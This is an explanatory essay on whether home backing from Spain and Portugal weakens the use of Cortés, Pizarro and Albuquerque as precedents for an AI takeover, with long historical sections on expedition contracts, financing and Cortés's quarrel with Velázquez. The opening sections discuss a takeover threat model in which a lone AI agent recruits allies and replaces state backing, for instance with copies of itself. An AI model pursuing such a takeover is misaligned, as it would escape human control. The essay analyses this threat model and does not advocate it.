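# Did the conquistadors' home backing set them apart from a lone AI agent?

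## What does the conquistador comparison claim, and what is the objection about home backing?

The conquistadors were Spanish and Portuguese soldiers and explorers who seized large parts of the Americas, and a string of ports around the Indian Ocean, in the decades after 1492, often with only a few hundred men. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) treat three of them, Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, as precedents for an AI takeover, in which an AI system gains lasting control over human societies without their consent. They argue that if so few people could bring down an empire of millions, an AI system might not need overwhelming power to do something similar. The best-known case for this view is *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), an essay for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI.

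One objection is that the conquistadors were not really on their own. They came from kingdoms with shipyards, gunsmiths, courts of law and plenty of young men willing to sail. A lone AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues its own aims without support from its developer or any state, has no such backing. Whether this difference undermines the comparison depends partly on sixteenth-century history and partly on what an AI system could find to replace that backing.

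### The three conquerors

Cortés landed on the Mexican coast in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. (These figures come from Kokotajlo, who took them from Wikipedia.) His target was the Aztec empire, which had several million subjects. Its capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake and had more than 200,000 people. He talked his way into the city, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for some months. In 1520 Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, sent Pánfilo de Narváez with a force about twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and took the survivors into his own army. An uprising then drove him out of the capital with heavy losses. He came back in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous allies, and took the city after a siege.

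Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The empire was much larger than the Aztec one, but an epidemic and a civil war had just devastated it. The emperor, Atahualpa, who had recently defeated his brother, agreed to a meeting. Pizarro ambushed him there, killed his retinue and held him captive for months while issuing orders in his name. He then had Atahualpa killed, allied with some of the Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco. A puppet emperor, Manco Inca, later rebelled and nearly won. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves, and they did not fully control the region until 1572.

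In 1506 Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan a campaign to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean and shut out other traders. According to Kokotajlo, he had carried it out by 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents were far richer and more populous than Portugal, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did. No epidemic or civil war helped him. But he wanted harbours, and he did not overthrow the empires behind them.

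### Kokotajlo's argument

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* argues against a model of takeover that Kokotajlo had heard from several people, including the AI researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano. In his paraphrase, given in a comment under the Alignment Forum copy of the essay, an entity that wants to take over the world needs more power than the rest of the world combined. It must therefore start out very strong, as China or the United States would, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. An AI system in a laboratory starts with next to nothing, so it would need something like god-like technology to get there. Kokotajlo later called a version of this "The China Argument", which holds that China is far more capable than any single human and still cannot take over the world, so an AI would have to be far more capable than any human too.

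Against this he sets the three conquests. Laid out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. If a conqueror needs more power than its opponents put together, small forces with modest advantages should not be able to overthrow much larger societies.
2. Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque led small forces with modest advantages, and they did overthrow or subdue much larger societies.
3. Three such successes from one corner of Europe within about thirty years are too many to put down to luck or individual genius.
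4. So the model is wrong about how conquest works.
5. An AI system could have an edge over people comparable to the edge these men had over their opponents.
6. So a takeover by a small AI "in mildly favorable circumstances" is less implausible than people sometimes think.

The comparison depends heavily on the Europeans' advantages having been "modest". Kokotajlo grants that they had better technology and, through experience, more of what he calls strategic and diplomatic cunning, but he denies that either advantage was overwhelming. In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he pointed out that guns took about two minutes to reload and that many Spaniards in Mexico swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. One reader of the essay quoted a military historian who put indigenous American armies thousands of years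 behind Old World armies in military technology, which would make the advantage in Mexico and Peru much more than modest. This objection does not apply to Albuquerque, whose enemies had gunpowder.

In the talk, Kokotajlo also argues for a rival model, in which takeover is mostly a diplomatic process of getting people to obey you. The conqueror offers a better Schelling point (an option that people settle on because they expect others to settle on it too) than other claimants to power, and beats these rivals one at a time. Each victory brings allies for the next fight, so initial power matters less than the ability to recruit along the way. Kokotajlo estimates that Cortés's army was 98 per cent indigenous.

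Kokotajlo deliberately kept his conclusion weak. He wrote that a single set of case studies proves nothing about AI, and warned that he was no historian and had read only encyclopaedia articles. He invited corrections, and readers offered them, mostly about disease. Matthew Barnett argued that smallpox and other Old World infections had destroyed these societies and that technology and strategy had little to do with it. Kokotajlo first added a caveat to his conclusion ("In times of chaos & disruption, at least"), then read more about the subject.

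Kokotajlo wrote down predictions before reading a 1,400-page nineteenth-century history of both conquests, and scored them afterwards. *Predictions questions about conquistadors* (2020) records, for example, his forecast that Cortés would turn out to have had more than a one in ten chance of winning without the epidemic. He judged this correct because Cortés had controlled the Aztec emperor for months before smallpox arrived. He withdrew the caveat, and after reading several more history books he commented on the essay, "I still like & endorse this post."

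That carries some weight on disease but much less on home backing, because he registered no predictions about home backing. His predictions covered disease, cunning and technology, the points his critics had raised.

### What he wrote about help from home

Kokotajlo wrote that all three conquests were "more or less completed without support from home". He acknowledged that Spain and Portugal sent reinforcements, but said that nothing close to the whole nation was fighting in either case. He concluded that these were "examples of non-state entities conquering states, so to speak".

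He conceded that Albuquerque "did have more reinforcements and support from home" than the other two, and that claiming to speak for a large state may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro their first audiences. In the comments he went further, saying that all three men gained from claiming to represent a powerful kingdom that would soon send more soldiers. He called Cortés's claim a plain lie, since the Spaniards who came next had orders to arrest Cortés.

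"Without support from home" could mean that no national army took part, which is true. It could also mean that the expeditions relied only on what they had brought with them, but Kokotajlo's own figures count against that. Cortés landed with about 500 men, lost many, and had about 1,000 at the siege. Replying to a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo listed "additional Spaniards with siege weapons" among the differences between the final assault and the earlier fighting in the city. To move from "without support from home" to "non-state entities", he needs something close to the second meaning, but his evidence supports only the first.

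### The objection as an argument

Nobody appears to have published the home-backing objection in full. Pieces of it turn up in passing. One reader of the essay protested that the Europeans who later conquered India "came with vast armadas", to which Kokotajlo answered that the armadas were a result of successful colonisation and that the British East India Company had been heavily outnumbered at Plassey, the battle that gave it its first large territory. Another piece appears in a later LessWrong essay, *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, whose author accepts the comparison with AI. Cortés could easily have lost, the essay argues, but European power in the Americas was growing, and in the long run the Aztecs had no realistic chance against a determined colonising effort. A critic can turn this around. If Cortés had died on the causeways out of Tenochtitlan, some other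 Spaniard could have tried again with what his men had learned, and a lone agent that fails has no compatriots to try again. (The essay has its own answer, which is that other AI systems might play the part of the other Europeans.)

Assembled from such remarks, the objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The conquistadors had home backing.
2. Without it they would have failed.
3. A lone AI agent has nothing that does the same work.
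4. So the conquistadors' success is little evidence of what such an agent could do.

Premises 1 and 2 are historical. Documents can largely settle whether the expeditions had backing, and of what sort. Whether they would have failed without it is a counterfactual, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as how close an expedition was to collapse when help arrived, or how similar adventurers fared with no state behind them. Premise 3 is about AI and does not depend on the history. The conclusion needs premises 2 and 3 together. Showing that Cortés depended entirely on Spanish ships would not establish the conclusion about AI, because an AI system might get the equivalent of ships elsewhere.

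Premise 2 is stronger than the objection requires. Suppose Cortés had an even chance of winning with home backing and would have had a one-in-five chance without it. He would then be a weaker precedent for a lone agent, but still a precedent. Most of the disagreement is likely to be over how much home backing improved his chances.

It is also unclear what "failed" means. A commenter on Kokotajlo's predictions, drawing on Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* and other recent histories, objected to the word "conquest". On this account, Cortés and Pizarro brought down two fairly new and widely hated empires with the help of local allies, and most people in those regions came under effective Spanish control only much later. If so, a small company toppled the ruler in a couple of years, but holding the country took generations, and it is hard to see how a few hundred men could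 have done that without settlers, officials and priests arriving from Spain. Kokotajlo replied that, for his purposes, the moment that matters is when the losers no longer have a realistic chance of throwing the invaders out, even if the worst comes decades later. That is a reasonable way to date a conquest, but it leaves open whether the losers lost that chance because of what Cortés's company could do or because more Spaniards kept coming.

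Even if all its premises are true, the objection doesn't refute all of Kokotajlo's case. His first aim was to refute the model in which a conqueror must be more powerful than everyone else combined. Even if all of Portugal is counted on Albuquerque's side, it was a tiny state facing vastly wealthier and more populous empires. So Albuquerque, the best supported of the three men, is still a counterexample to that model, at least for capturing and holding ports. But it is hard to use him as a precedent for an agent with no backing.

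### Four kinds of home backing

Home backing covers everything an expedition drew from its own society. It is too broad to argue about as a whole, but it divides fairly naturally into supply, reinforcements, legitimacy and shared culture.

Supply means the goods a force needs to keep going, such as powder, iron, ships and horses. Cortés started with 13 horses on a continent that had none, so replacing a dead one generally meant waiting for a ship. This dependence mattered because Kokotajlo, after his reading, ranked horses as the most important Spanish technology in both conquests, above steel and guns.

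During Manco Inca's rebellion, his forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but the Spaniards in Peru still held on. For an AI system, the equivalent of reinforcements would be more running copies of itself.

Legitimacy is a recognised right to command, which makes followers obey and officials accept the result. Albuquerque's command came from the king. His victories gave him no separate right to it, and rivals at home eventually manoeuvred him out of it. Claiming to speak for a king could also impress foreigners, as it did in the first audiences with the Aztec and Inca rulers, whether or not the claim was true.

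Shared culture is the common language, law, religion and experience that let followers work together without anyone teaching them how. A thought experiment in Kokotajlo's essay comes close to isolating its effect. In it, Cortés finds 500 local warriors, gives them all his equipment, trains them to use it expertly, and leaves. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have taken over Mexico, although they would have known the country far better than any Spaniard. He uses this to show that equipment alone does not explain the outcome, and attributes the rest to cunning gained from experience. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before sailing, the Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports and building forts around Africa.

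But a society accumulates that sort of experience and passes it on. Pizarro could learn from Cortés because they belonged to the same society. So the factor Kokotajlo relies on to explain the conquests is itself partly home backing, which the men had received before they sailed. An enemy could intercept a ship and a governor could revoke a commission, but neither could take away what 500 men already knew. An expedition could be cut off from supply for a year and still draw on a rich shared culture, which is one reason people give such different answers when asked whether the conquistadors had support from home.

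### Who "Spain" was

The phrase "backed by Spain" is vague about who helped the conquistadors as well as how. At least three parties with different interests backed a Spanish expedition.

The Crown was the monarchy with its councils and officials. It was an ocean away and could not answer requests quickly, but only it could make a successful adventurer a lawful governor. The rear base was friendly territory, beyond the enemy's reach, that supplied men and goods. For Cortés this was mainly Cuba and Hispaniola, and for Pizarro it was Panama. Private investors were the captains, merchants and officials who put their own money into ships and equipment and expected a share of the takings. One person could belong to more than one of these groups. Velázquez, for example, governed Cuba in the king's name and had also invested his own money in Cortés's venture. The Crown's role is simpler in the Portuguese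 case, since the king and Albuquerque planned the campaign together.

These parties could work against each other. In 1520 the governor of Cuba, the rear base, sent Narváez to arrest Cortés, but the soldiers, horses and weapons Narváez brought ended up in Cortés's army. That summer Cortés therefore had home backing in the form of reinforcements and supplies, but he had lost the governor's support, and the Crown had not yet ruled on their quarrel.

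## Who authorised and paid for the Spanish expeditions?

In the decades after 1492, the Spanish Crown usually licensed private captains to conquer territory in the Americas and seldom sent armies of its own. Under the licence, a contract called a capitulación, the captain paid for the conquest of a stated territory in return for offices there and a share of the gains. Catalan kings had made contracts of this form with shipowners since the fourteenth century. Ferdinand and Isabella used it for Columbus in April 1492, promising him the titles of admiral, viceroy and governor-general and a tenth of the riches from his voyage.

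A 1528 contract for the coast of Venezuela shows how the Crown and its contractors usually divided the costs. The contractors, agents of the Welser banking house in Augsburg, offered to bring 300 well-armed men at their own expense, and the Crown would owe them only what the contract granted. Del Vas Mingo argues in *Hernán Cortés, Capitulante* that such contracts drew in people and money that would never have moved unless private individuals were free to take the initiative, and that the Crown expanded quickly across the continent as a result.

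The Crown took its return mainly through the royal fifth, a levy of 20 per cent on captured or bartered treasure. Treasury officials went with the larger expeditions to weigh the metal and set the king's part aside. The captain and his men divided the rest into shares based on rank and on what each man had brought. At Cajamarca, where Pizarro captured Atahualpa, the usual share for a horseman was 8,880 pesos of gold, about twice a foot soldier's. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, who fought under Cortés in Mexico and wrote a history of the war in old age, recalled that a horseman's share after the fall of Tenochtitlan was only about 80 pesos, when a horse cost 800 or more.

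### Were they the king's army?

In a chapter of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* titled "Neither Paid Nor Forced", Restall (2003) calls the conquistadors "armed entrepreneurs" and disputes the popular picture of them as soldiers of the king. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, he argues that Spain had no professional army at the time and could not have afforded to send one across the Atlantic. The men drew no wages. They joined ventures that they called companies, hoped to come home richer, and sold each other goods and services along the way.

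Their known occupations fit this. *Financial History* (2016), citing the historian James Lockhart, gives the trades of 47 founders of Panama, the town from which Pizarro later sailed. Only three had military occupations. About two in five were artisans, including tailors, carpenters and barbers, and most of the others were merchants, managers, clerks or notaries.

Restall makes a strong case about who the followers were and how they expected to make money, but it doesn't show that the expeditions had no official standing. Pizarro's secretary, Xerez (1534), called him the emperor's captain general on the title page of *Verdadera relación de la conquista del Perú*, published in Seville. A company of unpaid volunteers could serve under a commander with royal rank. Officials could also order an expedition and leave its captain to pay. The *Colección de documentos inéditos para la historia de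 Chile* includes the testimony of Diego de Fuenmayor, who took 400 men to Peru on the orders of the royal court in Hispaniola and, by his own account, at his own cost.

### Pizarro's contract of 1529

Pizarro made two voyages down the Pacific coast before he had any contract with the Crown. For the first, in 1524, he had a licence from Pedrarias Dávila, the governor of the isthmus, and two partners, Diego de Almagro and a priest named Hernando de Luque. According to Quintana's *Francisco Pizarro* (1830), Luque put in 20,000 gold pesos, "his own or someone else's", while Pizarro and Almagro could offer only their labour and experience. Some later historians have doubted the partnership deed behind this figure. The partners bought a small second-hand ship and gathered 80 men and four horses, which was all they could find.

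A later governor, Pedro de los Ríos, refused further support, so Pizarro went to Spain in 1528 to appeal to the Crown. The encyclopaedia article *Capitulation of Toledo of 1529* recounts that he was briefly jailed in Seville for old debts before a royal order freed him. At court he showed Peruvian pottery, metal vessels and fine cloth. According to Prescott's *History of the Conquest of Peru* (1847), his money was running out while officials delayed, and he warned them that he would soon be in no condition to use any contract they gave him. On 26 July 1529 Queen Isabella, acting for her absent husband Charles V, signed the agreement at Toledo. Quintana's *Vidas de españoles célebres* prints the text as an appendix to its life of Pizarro.

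The Crown granted Pizarro the right to discover, conquer and settle about 200 leagues of coast, roughly 1,100 kilometres. It made him governor and captain general for life, with both civil and military command. He also became adelantado, an old title for the governor of a frontier, and alguacil mayor, or chief constable. He could build forts at his own expense and assign encomiendas, which entitled a Spaniard to the tribute and labour of a particular indigenous community. Settlers would at first pay a tenth on metal from mines instead of a fifth. They owed the full fifth from the start on gold from barter or plunder, which a conquering company could expect to find first.

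His salary was 725,000 maravedís a year, or about 1,600 gold pesos at 450 maravedís to the peso. He had to use it to pay a chief magistrate, ten squires, thirty foot soldiers, a physician and an apothecary. The salary was to come from royal revenues in Peru, so the Crown would owe him nothing unless he conquered territory there.

The Crown promised Pizarro some help in advance, offering 300,000 maravedís towards artillery and ammunition, 200 ducats (75,000 maravedís) to transport the guns, and 25 mares and 25 horses from the royal herds in Jamaica. These sums were small, and Pizarro had to find everything else. Still, a failed expedition would have cost the Crown some guns and horses, so Prescott's remark that the government took care to risk nothing itself is slightly too strong.

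In return, Pizarro had to raise 250 men, 150 from Spain and 100 from Spanish settlements in the Americas. He had six months to leave Spain, and another six to set out from Panama once he got there. He had to take royal treasury officials and priests, and obey the existing laws on the treatment of indigenous people. The Crown barred lawyers from the new colony because it expected them to stir up disputes.

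Pizarro never met his quota of men. In Prescott's account, royal inspectors were coming to check the ships in January 1530, so Pizarro slipped away with one vessel before they arrived. His brother Hernando told them that the missing men had gone ahead with Pizarro. About 180 men sailed from Panama a year later. Pizarro's royal title had helped him recruit, but it did not attract large numbers of volunteers to a country that few Spaniards had seen. Many more came after news of the gold had spread.

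The partners received very unequal terms under the contract. Almagro, who had recruited most of the men and organised most of the supplies, received 300,000 maravedís a year, the rank of a minor nobleman and command of a fortress at Tumbes, an Inca town the partners did not yet hold. Luque was to be bishop of Tumbes and protector of the Indians, with 1,000 ducats (375,000 maravedís) a year, more than Almagro. Pizarro kept all the governing offices, although he had reportedly promised to request the title of adelantado for Almagro. Pizarro and Almagro's quarrel over these terms and the territory later turned into a civil war.

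### Who paid for Cortés's fleet?

Cortés had no royal contract (capitulación) when he sailed for Mexico. He held a commission from Velázquez, who had a capitulación for the lands to the west. Cortés did not sign his own until 1529, the same year as Pizarro, and it was for exploring the Pacific.

The Crown contributed nothing to Cortés's fleet of 1519. The money came from Cortés, Velázquez, their creditors and the men who joined. Bernal Díaz wrote that Cortés was already in debt when Velázquez chose him, despite owning a gold mine and holding a good encomienda. Merchant friends then lent him 4,000 pesos in gold and 4,000 in goods against his encomienda and estate. Some followers had to borrow too. Cortés bought a mare for one well-born captain who could not afford a horse, and paid for it with gold ornaments from his own velvet robe.

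It is uncertain how much Cortés and Velázquez, the two main investors, each put in, because both later had reason to exaggerate. In July 1519 the town council that Cortés's men had set up at Veracruz wrote to the king that Cortés had paid about two-thirds of the cost, and that most of Velázquez's third had gone on wine, clothes and other goods to be sold to the men at a large mark-up. The councillors were Cortés's allies and the letter was part of their case against Velázquez, so the two-thirds figure is a partisan estimate. Velázquez claimed that the fleet was his and that he had paid for it. Neither side claimed that the king had paid.

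Cortés raised his money with even less help from the Crown than Pizarro, who had very little. But Cortés's private loans were still a form of home backing. They depended on his encomienda in Cuba, which lenders valued because Spanish officials had granted it and Spanish law protected it.

### Did Spain spend very little on the Americas?

A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk wrote that the Spanish government "directly spent very little on America" and that money flowed overwhelmingly towards Europe. He was answering a reader who doubted that revenue from conquered land could cover the cost of controlling it.

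The Crown put little money into the two famous conquests. It spent nothing on Cortés's fleet, and in Peru it promised 375,000 maravedís in cash, less than a tenth of what one ordinary horseman received in gold at Cajamarca. Xerez put the gold there at 1,326,539 pesos. With the silver, the haul was worth nearly 700 million maravedís. The royal fifth of that would be about 140 million, more than 350 times the promised cash. The conquerors also lent to the king. In one of the *Cartas de poder firmadas por Hernando Pizarro sobre bienes suyos*, dated 1566, Hernando authorised an agent to come to terms with the royal treasurer over money and gold that the king had ordered his officials to borrow.

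The Crown paid for much of the settlement that launched the Peruvian expeditions, though it did so years earlier and with other aims. In 1514 King Ferdinand fitted out a large fleet at royal expense and sent it to the isthmus of Panama under Pedrarias, with well over a thousand people on board. He offered the settlers land, indigenous labour and the right to work mines for ten years if they paid him a fifth of the gold. Pedrarias later founded the city of Panama, which became Pizarro's rear base. Almagro came out with this fleet, as did Bernal Díaz, who moved to Cuba and later joined Cortés.

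The budgets of the individual expeditions contained almost no royal money. Including the ports and settlers already in place raises the amount, and a critic who says the conquistadors had home backing can fairly include them.

### What the Crown supplied when it paid nothing

A title was worth money because other people had to respect it. Most of Cortés's followers received little gold. The lasting reward for men like them was an encomienda, and only one granted by a recognised governor had much chance of surviving a challenge. The thesis *The Pizarro Family Enterprise in Sixteenth-Century Peru* attributes Pizarro's rise to the highest offices in Peru to both the private character of his company and the Crown's political support.

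The Crown could also divide what it had granted. In 1534 it gave Almagro his own governorship, New Toledo, south of Pizarro's. But the Crown was too far away to keep rivals out. That same year Pedro de Alvarado, the governor of Guatemala, landed near Quito with about 500 men. Pizarro's contract did not stop him, and Almagro had to pay him 100,000 pesos to leave and hand over his ships and most of his army.

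Honours cost the Crown even less than offices. *El blasón y el linaje de Francisco Pizarro* describes the coat of arms that the queen granted Pizarro in November 1529, before he had conquered anything, and his admission to the military order of Santiago. The Crown eventually gave coats of arms to more than 400 conquerors, friars, indigenous nobles and towns. One indigenous lord from the island of Puná, who had fed Spanish forces, received a shield showing canoes full of provisions.

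Courts let these men make contracts with each other across an ocean. Pizarro won a judgment at the royal high court in Granada against Pedro de Barrantes, who had carried some of his gold to Spain, although Barrantes reopened the case when the court tried to enforce the judgment. Royal judges could also imprison the conquerors themselves. After Hernando Pizarro had Almagro executed in 1538, he sailed for Spain by way of Mexico because he feared the royal court in Panama would arrest him. Quintana thinks Hernando hoped to win over the king with treasure. Judges in Spain imprisoned him anyway, and he stayed in custody for about twenty years.

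The Crown affected expeditions most immediately by controlling who could sail. Anyone leaving Spain legally for the Americas needed permission from royal officials in Seville, who were supposed to turn away foreigners and recent converts from Judaism and Islam. Pizarro managed to evade the inspectors in Spain, but had more trouble in the colonies, where governors held this power. When Almagro returned to Panama for more men after Pizarro's first voyage, the governor, Pedrarias, banned recruiting. He cited Pizarro's losses, but according to Quintana he really wanted the men for a campaign against a rebellious lieutenant in Nicaragua. He lifted the ban when Luque and Almagro offered him a share of the profits without asking him to invest anything.

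## Did Cortés conquer Mexico for the Crown or in defiance of it?

Cortés claimed throughout the war to be acting for the king, Charles V, and he spent a great deal of gold and effort on getting the king to agree. He can still look like a rebel who managed without home backing, because he fought the whole war without a valid commission from anyone in Cuba or Spain. He took Tenochtitlan in August 1521, more than two years after breaking with Velázquez, the governor who had sent him, and Charles did not make him governor of Mexico until October 1522.

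Nearly everyone who described the quarrel at the time had a stake in it. Cortés wrote to the king to justify himself, and Velázquez wrote to royal officials to have Cortés punished. Bernal Díaz was one of the soldiers who had chosen Cortés as commander. The historian J. H. Elliott reads Cortés's letters as arguments for his own case and reconstructs the politics behind them in *Cortés, Velázquez and Charles V* (1986).

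### What Velázquez allowed

Under Spanish law only the Crown could authorise a conquest in the Americas. As Quijano (2019) explains in *La organización de las expediciones de exploración y conquista*, this power rested on the pope's grant of the western lands to the monarchs of Castile. Velázquez's instructions to Cortés, written in the king's name on 23 October 1518, gave him no permission to conquer or settle. Cortés was to look for Juan de Grijalva, whose fleet Velázquez had sent to the same coast earlier, and rescue Christians held captive in Yucatán. He could also explore and trade.

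*El legalismo de Hernán Cortés como instrumento de su conquista* (Valero Silva, 1965) prints extracts from Velázquez's instructions to Cortés. Velázquez wanted to know about gold, Amazons and people with dogs' faces. The proceeds of trade were to go into a chest with two or three locks, in front of a notary. Cortés had to treat the inhabitants well and keep card players out of his company. He was also to take formal possession of the land with full ceremony, so Velázquez did want a legal claim to it.

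Velázquez could not give Cortés the right to settle because he did not yet have it himself. He was only the deputy of Diego Colón, Columbus's son and the hereditary admiral of the Indies. To escape Colón's authority, he had sent agents to court to ask for the title of adelantado and his own licence to conquer and settle. Elliott thinks Velázquez sent Cortés mainly to keep his claim alive while he waited for an answer. When Cortés later bypassed Velázquez and went directly to the king, he was copying what Velázquez had been doing to Colón.

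Velázquez accepted that he could not foresee everything, and in clause 27 he authorised Cortés to deal with emergencies in whatever way best served God and the monarchs. Elliott believes that Cortés had this clause inserted with an unauthorised settlement already in mind.

Velázquez soon regretted his choice. Bernal Díaz recalled that people told the governor that Cortés had left Santiago secretly and was already in rebellion. Velázquez sent two servants to Trinidad, another Cuban port, with orders to cancel the appointment, hold the fleet and arrest Cortés. Francisco Verdugo, his brother-in-law, was in charge there but refused to use force. Velázquez then sent similar orders to his lieutenant in Havana, but nobody there stopped Cortés either, and the fleet left Cuba in February 1519.

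Cortés had good reason to hurry. He followed news from court and could expect Velázquez to get his licence soon, because Velázquez's patron, Bishop Juan Rodríguez de Fonseca of Burgos, had recently regained control of the affairs of the Indies. If the licence had arrived while Cortés was still in Cuba, clause 27 would have been useless to him. Charles granted the licence on 13 November 1518, three weeks after Velázquez signed the instructions, but the news took months to cross the Atlantic.

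### How the company became a town

The expedition landed near present-day Veracruz in April 1519. Many of the men were friends or relatives of Velázquez and wanted to go home with the gold they had collected. Bernal Díaz wrote that three of Cortés's supporters visited him after midnight and told him in confidence that Cortés had advertised the voyage in Cuba as a settling expedition, although he had authority only to trade. They warned that if the expedition returned now, Velázquez would take all the gold, as he had done before. They wanted the men to settle the country in the king's name and elect Cortés as captain until the king could decide.

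When Velázquez's friends protested, Cortés said he agreed with them and ordered everyone to embark the next day. His supporters then demanded that he stay. He let them persuade him, on condition that they make him chief justice and captain general and give him a fifth of the gold left after the king's fifth. Bernal Díaz thought the share of gold was the worst of these concessions.

The men needed a right to stay, and Cortés needed to replace the authority he had from Velázquez. He used a cabildo, or town council, which in Castile could claim authority directly under the king. The councillors described the procedure in a letter to Charles and his mother, Queen Juana, dated 10 July 1519, which Francis MacNutt translated in *Letters of Cortés* (1908). The men formally required Cortés to stop trading and found a town. He took a day to consider, then agreed and named the town's magistrates and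 councillors himself. The next day the new council asked to see his instructions from Velázquez, examined them, and ruled that his powers under them had expired. It then elected him chief justice and captain in the king's name, until the monarchs made other arrangements.

So the council that appointed Cortés was one he had appointed himself. MacNutt suspected that he listened to the proceedings with "tongue in his cheek". But the argument had a basis in Castilian law. As Elliott explains, the *Siete Partidas*, a thirteenth-century legal code, described the king and his subjects as a community bound together against selfish private interests, and allowed a law to be set aside if all the good men of the land demanded it. In this argument, Cortés's soldiers were the good men of the land, and Velázquez, who wanted only to trade, was the selfish official.

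According to Bernal Díaz, the founders of the town, Villa Rica de la Vera Cruz, had Velázquez's instructions attached to the deed of appointment so that the king could see they were hiding nothing. A petition from the company, dated 20 June 1519, survives. Schwaller and Nader, in *The First Letter from New Spain*, identify 318 signers, who risked a charge of treason by renouncing Velázquez. That is well over half of a company of about 500, which is surprising if Bernal Díaz was right that the governor's friends had originally been in the majority. Some may have signed because they thought it unsafe to refuse.

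On 1 July a ship arrived from Cuba with news that the king had granted Velázquez the right to conquer and settle. This badly weakened the legal argument of Cortés and his men, who had just renounced Velázquez.

### The appeal to the king

Nine days later the councillors wrote to the monarchs as if they had not heard this news. They asked the monarchs to give Velázquez no office in the new country and to revoke any he already had. They accused him of running Cuba for his own profit and of buying the island's representatives with grants of indigenous labourers. They also asked for a judicial inquiry into his government, and a royal warrant for Cortés to govern until the country was conquered and at peace.

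The letter shows the case Cortés wanted to put to the king, but it is poor evidence of how the decision to settle came about. Fitch (2004), in *Cortés Defends His Decision to Conquer Mexico*, a teaching page for the American Historical Association, calls it "an extremely problematic document" and attributes it to a committee of men loyal to Cortés. Elliott thinks Cortés largely dictated it. On either view, the story that the soldiers pushed a reluctant captain into founding a town suited Cortés very well. Bernal Díaz also supported Cortés, but his description of the secret canvassing undermines that story.

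Two envoys, Alonso Hernández Puertocarrero and Francisco de Montejo, sailed for Spain on 26 July. Montejo had been a leader of Velázquez's faction until Cortés won him over. Besides the royal fifth, they carried the rest of the gold, silver and jewels the company had collected, including a great gold wheel that represented the sun and a silver one for the moon. The company gave up its own share to impress the king. Most of these men had come to get rich, and some had borrowed money to come, so this sacrifice is better evidence of their intentions than the professions of loyalty in the letter.

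According to Bernal Díaz, the soldiers also wrote their own letter to King Charles. They told him that if Fonseca sent somebody to govern them, they would refer the matter to the king before obeying, and would then do whatever the king ordered. They were promising to obey the king, but the promise also gave them an excuse to disobey every official below him until his answer arrived.

Some of Velázquez's remaining friends planned to seize a boat and warn him about the treasure ship. Cortés hanged two of them. Soon afterwards he disabled his own ships. According to Elliott, he did this mainly to cut the company off from Cuba, though the crews were also a useful addition to the army. In mid-August he marched inland.

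### The governor's army

The envoys had strict orders to avoid Cuba, but Montejo stopped at his estate there and showed the treasure to his steward. The steward told Velázquez, who sent two ships after the envoys but failed to catch them. Velázquez wrote angrily about Cortés in *Carta de Diego Velázquez al licenciado Figueroa*, a letter of 17 November 1519 to a royal judge in Santo Domingo, the capital of Hispaniola. He said he had treated Cortés as a friend and honoured him above better-born candidates. He reported that the ship carried gold worth more than 300,000 castellanos (a Spanish gold coin), and that people believed it was heading for a foreign country. It had in fact reached Seville by early November. He asked the judge to inform the king and Fonseca, and warned that other bad men would follow Cortés's example if he went unpunished.

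Velázquez also announced that he was sending Pánfilo de Narváez to Mexico. Velázquez now had a royal licence for the country and regarded Cortés as a criminal, but royal officials in Santo Domingo did not accept that this entitled him to attack another Spaniard. On 24 December the Crown's prosecutor there, Juan Carrillo, brought charges against both Cortés and Velázquez. In the record printed with Velázquez's letter, Carrillo accused Cortés of making war on the Indians without the king's express licence and of rebelling with the fleet. He accused Velázquez of raising an army against Cortés, also without licence. He feared that the Indians would rise if they saw Christians fighting each other.

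The high court in Santo Domingo sent one of its judges, Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, to stop the expedition. He failed, and sailed with it as a witness. Narváez arrested him after landing in Mexico in April 1520. On 27 May Cortés defeated and captured Narváez, and most of Narváez's men joined Cortés's army.

By then Charles had declined to condemn Cortés, although nobody in Mexico could have known it. Velázquez's chaplain had persuaded officials in Seville to impound the envoys' ship and treasure, and the envoys followed the court from Barcelona to Tordesillas, where they saw Charles in March. Fonseca urged him to declare Cortés a rebel. But Charles badly needed money, and in April he received the treasure. He put off the decision, ordered officials to return the envoys' confiscated funds, and sailed for Germany on 20 May, a week before Narváez lost his battle. Castile was by then in revolt against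 Charles, which made it easy for Fonseca to present Cortés as one more rebel.

Postponement was enough for Cortés for the time being, but the dispute had already done him serious harm in Mexico. The uprising that drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan began while he was away fighting Narváez, so one part of Spanish authority had nearly ruined his conquest.

When Kokotajlo said Cortés lied by claiming that his king would soon send more soldiers, he had Narváez's army in mind. He is right that in 1519 Cortés had no royal commission and no promise of royal troops. His point about bluffing is also fair, since the Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, had no practical way to check the claim with Spain.

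But Cortés also had to convince Spaniards that he represented the king, and they were harder to fool. His own men had seen his instructions, and Narváez's men had been sent by the man who wrote them. Cortés could tell them that the king was likely to make him governor, but not that he already was governor. They could judge how likely that was from what they knew of Spanish law and politics.

### Tapia and the decree of 1522

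Cortés wrote to Charles again in October 1520, after losing the capital and while preparing to retake it. He still did not know what the king thought. He wrote that Moctezuma had voluntarily accepted Charles as overlord, that the country therefore already belonged to Charles, and that Velázquez and Narváez were to blame for the uprising. Elliott points out that some of the speeches Cortés attributed to Moctezuma have Christian overtones that are hard to believe from an Aztec ruler. The supposed transfer let Cortés present his war as the recovery of a province that already belonged to the king.

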